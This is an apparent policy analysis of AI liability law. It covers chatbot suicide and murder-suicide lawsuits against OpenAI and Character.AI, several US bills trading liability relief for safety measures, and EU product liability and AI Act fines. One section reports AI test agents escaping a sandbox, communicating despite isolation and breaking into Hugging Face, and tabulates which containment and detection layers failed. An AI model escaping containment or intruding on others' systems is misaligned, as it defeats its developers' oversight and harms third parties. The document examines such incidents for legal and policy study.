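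"Strict" product liability is less of a compromise between Weil and Ramakrishnan than it might seem. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that courts have moved it towards negligence for flawed designs and inadequate warnings. A victim usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, or that a proper warning was missing. Liability is truly strict mainly for manufacturing defects, such as a cracked bottle. If every copy of a chatbot behaves badly, the problem is closer to a design defect, so victims face many of the same questions as in a negligence case. *Law Proofing the Future* describes truly strict liability as a viable option for AI, but applying it would mean reversing the courts' move towards negligence.

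### What counts as diligence in the chatbot lawsuits

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California court. According to the complaint, which Ramakrishnan summarises, Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024 to beat Google by one day. The parents allege that this left one week for safety evaluation that had been planned to take months, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to look for weaknesses.

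OpenAI's answer, filed that November, also relies on testing. The company says that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including for effects on users' mental health, and that a published scorecard shows the model passed. It also cites its models' built-in safeguards and its testing after release. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI also argued that Raine's misuse of the chatbot caused or contributed to his death and that he broke the company's terms of use. The family's lawyer replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

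Raine's parents judge OpenAI's diligence by how long the testing took and who objected, while OpenAI points to the results. Neither measure is enough, because a week could be adequate for some tests, and a good score means little if the tests didn't resemble Raine's conversations. He began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and only later discussed suicide with it, so a test made up of short exchanges might have missed the danger.

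His parents' allegation about the rushed launch also raises a problem of causation, because even if a week was too short, they have to connect the missing tests to his death. It might be easier to show that OpenAI should have noticed what was happening in his conversations, months after the launch. Ramakrishnan thinks developers should sometimes be liable for failing to install readily available monitoring for signs of distress, though he would let judges screen such claims strictly.

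Strict liability would shorten the case. The launch schedule would matter only for punitive damages, and OpenAI couldn't avoid paying compensation by pointing to its testing. But the parties would still argue about whether ChatGPT caused the death and whether Raine's use of it should reduce the damages.

Courts have ruled in comparable cases, but the rulings give little guidance on how much care is enough. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, another case about a teenager's suicide. Ramakrishnan treats this as some evidence that victims of flagrant malfunctions can get to a jury under existing law. But the case never reached a jury, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four related cases.

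Another pair of lawsuits concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates say that ChatGPT fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge ruled in April 2026 that the Soelberg estate's lawsuit could continue alongside the Adams estate's state-court case, which has since joined a dozen others against OpenAI. The judge noted that the risk to users and the risk to other people raise different questions. This matters for liability because OpenAI can say that a user accepted its terms or misused the product, but the conversations were Soelberg's, so the Adams estate's claim is closer to that of a neighbour hit by flying rock.

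The number of cases is growing quickly. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a similar suit, in which the plaintiff blames a lack of safeguards. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October. The states filed separately but coordinated their cases and share lawyers. States can often seek civil penalties as well as compensation, so these cases may show how much a court would reduce a penalty because the developer took precautions.

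### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents ran on two OpenAI models, one of them still in development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in a report commissioned by OpenAI that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

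The test had several layers of protection, and outsiders could probably have checked most of them in advance.

| Precaution | What went wrong | Who could have checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the agents off the internet | They got out through a flaw that OpenAI didn't know about | Outside security testers |
| Keeping the agents apart | They found a way to communicate | An evaluator with access to the test environment |
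| Matching the safeguards to the models' abilities | OpenAI apparently underestimated how well the models could hack | Independent evaluators, before the full test |
| Noticing an escape | OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, a week after the attack ended | An auditor running a practice escape |

An outside check might still have missed the unknown flaw. The failure to keep the agents apart and the slow detection seem easier to find, because testing for them doesn't require knowing how an escape would happen.

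#### How English law might treat it

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that explains how English law applies to new technology, published the final version of its legal statement on AI in 2026. Such statements interpret existing law and don't bind the courts, so a new form of strict liability would have to come from judges or Parliament.

UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) considers what would happen if both companies were English. OpenAI might not have been negligent if the flaw in its software wasn't reasonably evident. The blog compares OpenAI to the mill owner in *Rylands v Fletcher*, who didn't know that the old shafts under his reservoir were badly filled in and led to his neighbour's mine. AI companies now know more about what their agents can do, so they would find it harder to excuse another escape.

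The comparison may understate OpenAI's fault, because water doesn't look for a way out. A company that tests how well its agents can hack should expect them to look for flaws it hasn't found, so not knowing about a particular flaw is a poor excuse for relying on one barrier. A court could also reasonably ask why OpenAI had no quicker way to notice an escape. This applies Ramakrishnan's argument about residual risk to a test instead of a release.

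*Rylands* itself probably wouldn't help Hugging Face, because English courts now apply the rule only to isolated escapes from land. Its foreseeability test would otherwise suit an escaped AI agent well, since the defendant has to have foreseen the general kind of harm but not how it would happen. Hugging Face might do better with trespass to goods, a claim for interfering with someone's property. In 2026 the High Court found Saudi Arabia liable in trespass for deliberately infecting a critic's phones with spyware, but no court has yet decided a similar case about an accidental intrusion. According to the UK Human Rights Blog, there is a case for a new strict liability because claimants can't look inside an AI system to find out what went wrong, but one is unlikely because most of the reported incidents could already support a negligence claim.

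Product liability wouldn't fill the gap. The British statute excludes software and protects only consumers. The EU's new rules will cover software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, but they too protect only consumers, who have to show a defect. A separate European proposal would have made it easier for other victims to prove their claims, but it failed in 2025.

#### Losses that neither rule covers

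Another problem is that American negligence law mainly protects people against physical injury and property damage. Ramakrishnan describes a company that spends a lot of money investigating an AI agent's intrusion, although the agent destroyed nothing. The company may have no claim, even if the developer was careless. He wants courts to extend the developer's duty of care to cases like this, borrowing from the criminal law on computer misuse.

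Switching to strict liability might not solve the problem, because the rule for abnormally dangerous activities also mainly covers physical harm. A legislature that wants developers to pay for intrusions has to specify which losses they are liable for, whether liability is strict or fault-based.

### The same escape under three rules

Anthropic has also had trouble with rogue agents, according to the UK Human Rights Blog. Because the details of such incidents vary, hypothetical incidents make the rules easier to compare. In each row below, agents being tested cause $10 million of losses that the law covers. The last column adds a fine to full compensation. The standard fine is $20 million, and a regulator can reduce it to $5 million for good precautions or increase it for a repeat offence, much as UEFA's panels adjust fines for football clubs.

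| What happened | Strict liability | Negligence | Compensation plus a graded fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents escape through a flaw that good testing had missed | $10 million | Probably nothing | $15 million |
| An employee leaves the test connected to the internet by mistake | $10 million | Almost certainly $10 million | $30 million |
| The agents escape again through a similar flaw | $10 million | Probably $10 million | More than $30 million |

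Under strict liability, the developer pays the same damages for each of the three escapes. That gives it a reason to prevent all of them, but the amount doesn't reflect how badly it behaved. Negligence treats the first row differently from the others, but leaves the victim in that row to bear the loss. Ramakrishnan's malfunction inference would help that victim get to a jury, because breaking into a computer system is a crime when a person does it. The developer could still win by showing that its testing was good.

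The graded fine distinguishes all three cases and fully compensates the victim. But a careful developer pays more under it than under either of the other rules, which might discourage useful tests. A regulator could fix that by waiving the fine in the first row, so that the developer would owe the same $10 million as under strict liability.

OpenAI would probably not qualify for the lowest fine under such a rule. Its attempt to isolate the agents should count in its favour, but a discount for reacting quickly would be hard to justify because Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The regulator would also need the test logs and would have to judge whether OpenAI should have known how capable its models were.

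A regulator can also act when nobody has been harmed. As Choi explains, a court can't find a driver negligent for running a red light if nobody gets hurt, but the police can still issue a ticket. If agents escape from a sandbox and an engineer stops them before they reach another company, there is no victim who could sue the developer, but a regulator could still fine it for a weak sandbox.

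## AI laws and bills that trade liability for safety measures

Three American bills have offered AI developers relief from liability in exchange for safety measures, and none has become law with that relief intact. One stalled in Illinois in May 2026, a federal bill has not advanced beyond committee, and California passed the third only after removing almost all of its liability protection. Other American proposals would extend developers' liability, as will the European Union's new product liability rules. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer's safety commitments can affect the fine it pays to the regulator, but not the compensation it owes a victim.

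### Illinois: immunity for publishing a safety protocol

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would have let frontier developers escape liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model also had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

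To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until it released the model, and publish a report on its test results and its response to any risks it found. It would have lost the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, but not if it was merely careless.

The protocol had to summarise the developer's tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity, but the bill set no minimum for any of them. The protocol also had to explain "whether and how" the developer used outside assessors, so a developer could comply by writing that it used none. Nobody had to check the documents, and the developer could redact trade secrets and other proprietary information. The developer had to follow the protocol only before release, so it could stop monitoring the model a month later and stay immune, unless a court considered that reckless.

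A developer with a broadly similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's code of practice for AI, or by signing an agreement that let a federal agency evaluate its models. The agreement had to let the government publish information about the evaluations, but the models didn't have to pass them.

The $1 billion threshold would have given developers a financial incentive to let large incidents grow. Suppose a careless developer's agents attack a payment network. Under ordinary negligence law, the developer owes the full amount if the damage is $900 million, but it owes nothing if the damage reaches $1 billion. A developer that limited a $1.2 billion attack to $800 million would be $800 million worse off than if it had failed to contain it. Deliberately letting the attack grow would probably count as reckless, but failing to pay for a fast response team beforehand might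 not.

In principle, full immunity is the right kind of relief for a developer that could not pay for a catastrophe, because a partial discount would barely change what it expects to pay. But SB 3444 required very little in return. The developer in Ramakrishnan's example, with $5 billion in assets and a possible $200 billion accident, already chooses the basic safety programme under strict liability, at an expected cost of $60 million. If that programme and some published documents were enough for immunity, the developer's expected cost would fall to little more than $10 million, and it would have no financial reason to adopt the advanced programme.

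OpenAI supported the bill. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes this as a notable shift for a company that had mostly opposed restrictive bills, and reports that critics found the measure unusually permissive. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Senate extended the committee deadline three times and then returned the bill to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026. The record to that date shows no vote. The bill will lapse when the legislature's term ends in January 2027 unless the Senate revives it.

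In the same session the legislature passed a different bill, SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). It requires large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year to check whether they comply with the law. Governor Pritzker had indicated that he would sign it. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the audit duty would begin in 2028 and that only the state could enforce the law. SB 3444, by contrast, offered immunity without requiring any verification.

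### The RISE Act: immunity for disclosure

The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis, has a narrower scope. It would protect developers when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI product to serve a client and the product makes an error. (New York's similarly named RAISE Act is a separate law about safety protocols.)

Before deployment, the developer would have to publish a model card describing the product's training data, testing, limitations and safeguards. It would also have to publish the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including prompts that users don't see and guidance for the people who rate its answers. The developer would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures and appropriate uses.

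These conditions are tougher than those in Illinois. A developer could redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. Outsiders could then compare the specification with the product's behaviour. But no agency would check the documents before an accident, and the model card would only have to be as rigorous as those of the developer's peers. If the whole industry tested its products badly, a developer could meet that standard by frankly describing its own bad testing.

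A developer would lose the immunity for recklessness or wilful misconduct. It would also lose the immunity if it failed to update the documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a serious new failure, and that omission caused a later injury. Because the 30 days for a failure start only when the developer discovers it, a developer could avoid having to update the documents about failures by not looking for them. The rule thus has the familiar problem of rewarding ignorance, although publishing the test methods would make it easier to see how thoroughly a developer had looked.

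Suppose a medical chatbot recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, a doctor prescribes it and the patient suffers $2 million of harm. The doctor or her insurer pays if she was careless. But if a careful doctor would have made the same mistake, the patient recovers nothing, even if the developer tested the chatbot badly. The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) denies that this is "blanket immunity", because professionals remain responsible for their advice. That is a good answer when the professional can easily check the output, but it becomes weaker as professionals rely on AI for work they could not do themselves.

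The bill would hardly affect liability for catastrophes, since most of those would not involve a professional's error in serving a client. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* still listed the bill in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, six months after the bill's planned effective date. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### California: from immunity to a piece of evidence

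The first version of California's SB 813, from March 2025, offered nearly the same bargain as Ball's proposal for private certifiers. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes it, the state's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defence to all claims except those of intentional misconduct.

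This went further than Ball's safe harbour, which covers harm from customers' misuse. It also protected businesses that used a certified product. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee pointed out that the company would be better off not examining the software, because then nobody could show that it intended the harm.

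The committee also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of bodies would qualify. With so few competitors, standards might fall more slowly, but a developer needs only one lenient certifier. Consumer lawyers opposed the bill. The industry's main lobbyists, the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet, also opposed it, even though it offered developers near-total immunity. They objected to its vague criteria and to the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies.

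The legal benefit then shrank as follows.

| Version of SB 813 | Who would assess the AI product | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private body designated by the attorney general | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The same | Rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | Private body designated by a new state commission | None among the listed provisions |
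| June 2026 | Auditors applying the commission's standards | None, though missing a standard would not by itself create liability |
| September 2026, enacted | Auditors designated by the Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case |

The first amendment to SB 813 removed most of the protection. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a victim could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. But a victim suing for negligence has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway, so the presumption would have added little to the ordinary burden of proof. By January 2026, the presumption was no longer among the provisions listed in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), although an old cost estimate in the same document still included it.

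Governor Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026, together with AB 1405. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), keeps only a very small benefit in litigation. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

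This provision changes almost nothing in a negligence case. The state's consumer lawyers had argued from the start that courts could already consider compliance with a good standard. The provision may matter more under strict product liability, where a developer's efforts might otherwise be irrelevant. It could also help victims, because it covers any audit under the standard, including one with damning results.

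The benefit is not available yet either. The agency has until January 2028 to publish its criteria, and developers don't have to hire an auditor. A developer may pay its auditor market rates but can't make payment depend on the result. An auditor may still be lenient with a client to keep its business. In the 2025 versions, the attorney general could revoke a certifier's designation if a product it had certified caused significant harm. The enacted law doesn't list this among the grounds the agency must consider, so auditors face less risk if a product they approved proves dangerous.

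In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would use licensed private verifiers without offering immunity from liability. As the Assembly committee describes it, large frontier developers would have to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year and give it unredacted records, and a federal centre could refer problems to the Attorney General.

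### American proposals to extend liability

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill introduced by U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, offers developers no safe harbour. It would let people sue for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. On the last claim, the developer would be strictly liable, even if it had "exercised all possible care".

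How strict this is depends on what counts as defective, which the bill doesn't define for the strict claim. A victim who claims careless design would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The bill doesn't require this for the strict claim, but courts might, as they have in ordinary product liability, and that would bring the claim closer to negligence. The bill's definition of "design" includes unexpected skills and behaviours, so a developer couldn't easily argue that a surprising capability was not part of its product.

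Under the AI LEAD Act, following safety regulations would help a developer only a little. In claims over design and warnings, a product that breaks a safety rule is automatically defective with respect to the risks the rule addresses. If the product complies, a court may take that into account but can still find a defect. The U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *AI LEAD Act*, emphasises that it prescribes no particular steps for developing AI. Developers would have to decide for themselves which precautions were worth taking, as under strict liability in the economic model.

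The bill also addresses the judgment-proof problem in an unusual way, by letting victims recover from the deployer (the person or business that used the system) if the developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach. A hospital chain might then refuse to buy from a developer with few assets, or insist that it carry insurance. This could work well for large customers, but a small clinic can't afford to pay for a developer's mistakes or influence how the developer trains its models. The rule also doesn't help when agents escape from an in-house test, because there is no customer to sue.

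Under the AI LEAD Act, victims could recover for financial and reputational injury as well as physical harm, which would fill some of the gaps in negligence law. But the section on who may sue lists only public officials, individuals and groups of individuals, so a company that spent millions investigating a break-in by AI agents might have no claim. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law. This might compensate earlier victims, but it cannot change what precautions developers took at the time. In August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as only introduced, and it too will lapse in January.

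Senator Marsha Blackburn included similar claims in a much larger draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, on 18 March 2026. According to her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), developers would have a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users and could face lawsuits over defective products. The draft would also repeal Section 230, the law that generally protects online services from lawsuits over what their users post.

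Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) adds that the draft would void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. Developers of advanced AI that refused mandatory federal evaluations would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The fines give even a judgment-proof developer a reason to cooperate, but they penalize only the refusal to be tested and not poor safety. The draft had not been formally introduced two days after its release.

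### The EU's product liability directive

Directive 2024/2853, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. The old rules still cover models released earlier, but a substantial later update can count as a new product.

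A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the maker presented the product, how people could reasonably be expected to use or misuse it, whether it can learn new behaviour after release, and which safety rules apply. Because the test concerns the product rather than the maker's conduct, a developer can't escape liability by proving that it tested a chatbot for a year. A company also isn't liable just because its product did harm. For example, a navigation app that sends a driver down a slow road isn't defective.

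The directive considerably eases the victim's burden of proof. Once a victim has made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect, unless the developer disproves it, if the developer refuses to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Ramakrishnan would allow a jury, but not require it, to infer carelessness from a flagrant malfunction, so the European rule on malfunctions will help victims more.

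The developer has a defence if it can prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when it released the product or while the product remained under its control. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the EU's Court of Justice held that the standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, not the usual practice in the industry. Unlike a due diligence defence, this one does not depend on how careful the developer was. It can fail because of a relevant paper that a careful developer never read, and it succeeds if nobody could have found the defect, even if the developer was careless.

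It is unclear how often the defence would work for AI. Researchers may be unable to predict a particular dangerous behaviour, but they know that models sometimes behave unexpectedly. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English court applied the old directive to blood infected with hepatitis C. No test could yet identify the infected bags, but doctors knew that some blood carried the virus, and the judge held that the defence did not cover a known risk merely because it was unavoidable. If EU courts take the same view of AI, developers will be liable for much of the unpredictable behaviour that Weil says escapes negligence law. Developers will still avoid liability for it if the courts treat each newly discovered behaviour as a separate unknown defect.

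The reference to the maker's control matters more for AI than for most products. Suppose a developer releases a chatbot in March 2027, researchers publish a test in June that reveals a dangerous flaw, and the chatbot injures someone in September. If the developer could still update the chatbot, it can't rely on the state of scientific knowledge in March. Developers therefore have a good reason to follow new research and fix old models, which a certificate issued once before release would not give them. Member states can exclude the defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive.

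The directive's main limit is who can claim, since it covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. The hospital that lost $10 million when a model damaged its computers could recover nothing, though a patient injured by the failure might. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. The directive does not generally require companies to carry insurance, so the judgment-proof problem remains, although member states may set up compensation funds for victims of insolvent companies.

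### Commitments and fines under the EU AI Act

Since August 2026, Article 101 of the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose AI models that intentionally or negligently break their obligations. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In setting the fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice.

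The code, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Its chapter on safety applies to the most capable models and commits signatories to write a safety framework, report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, disclose serious incidents and usually allow independent outside evaluation. Article 101 doesn't specify how much these commitments should reduce the fine, or even require that they reduce it, though that seems to be the intent.

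Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion commits a breach that carries a maximum fine of €600 million. The Commission would have imposed €400 million but reduces the fine to €300 million because of the developer's commitments under the EU code. If the breach injured people, they can still claim their full losses under national law or the Product Liability Directive. Under SB 3444, by contrast, a developer that agreed to be bound by the EU code could have qualified for complete immunity after an accident that killed 100 people.

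Article 101 of the EU AI Act refers to promises, not to precautions already taken, so a developer could sign the code of practice and then do as little as possible. But the AI Office can demand documents and evaluate the model itself, so it can check much better than a court whether the developer kept its promises. It would be sensible to give little credit for signing and more for commitments the developer has demonstrably met.

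The fines can apply before any catastrophe, but the cap may be too low to deter smaller companies. In the earlier example, the developer with $5 billion in assets saved $145 million by choosing the basic safety programme over the comprehensive one. If its annual turnover were below about $4.8 billion, no single fine could be that large. The Commission's power to restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market may deter such a developer more.

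### Comparing the texts

The table applies the tests suggested by economic theory. "Relief" here includes any way precautions or compliance can reduce what a developer pays.

| Text and latest status | Relief | Does it grow with real care? | Is the standard demanding? | Who can verify compliance? | Does it matter to a developer that can't pay? | Who bears uncompensated loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
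| Illinois SB 3444: stalled, May 2026 | Immunity for critical harms | No; it is all or nothing | No | Nobody before an accident | Yes | Victims of the largest accidents |
| RISE Act: in committee, June 2026 | Immunity for errors in professional work | No | For disclosure, but not for safety | Readers of the documents; a court afterwards | Rarely, because most such claims are small | Clients of professionals who were not careless |
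| SB 813, first version: replaced, May 2025 | Complete defence | No, once certified | It depends on the certifier | The private certifier | Yes | Anyone a certified product injures |
| SB 813, enacted: signed September 2026 | An audit counts as evidence | Perhaps, if the court studies the results | Unknown until the state publishes its criteria | Designated auditors, if the developer hires one | Barely | The same people as before |
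| AI LEAD Act: introduced, August 2026 | Compliance with regulations counts as evidence in some claims | Little | Yes | Courts | Little, but deployers may have to pay instead | Victims, if the deployer is insolvent too |
| Blackburn draft: unintroduced, March 2026 | None for diligence in its main strict claim | No | Yes | Courts and federal evaluators | No, but the daily fines would | Victims of insolvent developers |
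| EU Product Liability Directive: for products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Defence for undiscoverable defects | No; it depends on scientific knowledge | Yes | Courts, which can order disclosure | Yes, if a court accepts it | Businesses, and victims of undiscoverable defects |
| EU AI Act, Article 101: fines possible since August 2026 | Probably a lower fine | It could, at the Commission's discretion | Moderately | The AI Office | Yes, up to the cap | Nobody loses compensation because of it |

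SB 3444 and the first version of SB 813 are the only American bills with liability relief large enough to influence a judgment-proof developer. Both would have granted this relief for passing a single threshold, and neither gave developers a reason to go further. The first version of SB 813 was better designed because an independent party would at least have examined the product. Some states' existing cybersecurity safe harbours resemble that version, but the losses from stolen data are usually much smaller.

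California's new auditors could eventually supply the verification that SB 3444 lacked. A later bill could, for example, offer developers relief from punitive damages if they had a good audit, without reducing victims' compensation. That reward would be modest and would matter little to a developer facing a $200 billion claim.

SB 3444 and the first version of SB 813 would have given developers immunity without requiring insurance or creating a compensation fund. Under SB 3444, the families of 100 people killed by a careless developer's model would have had no public fund to claim from. When American law limited liability for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries, it also provided compensation for victims.
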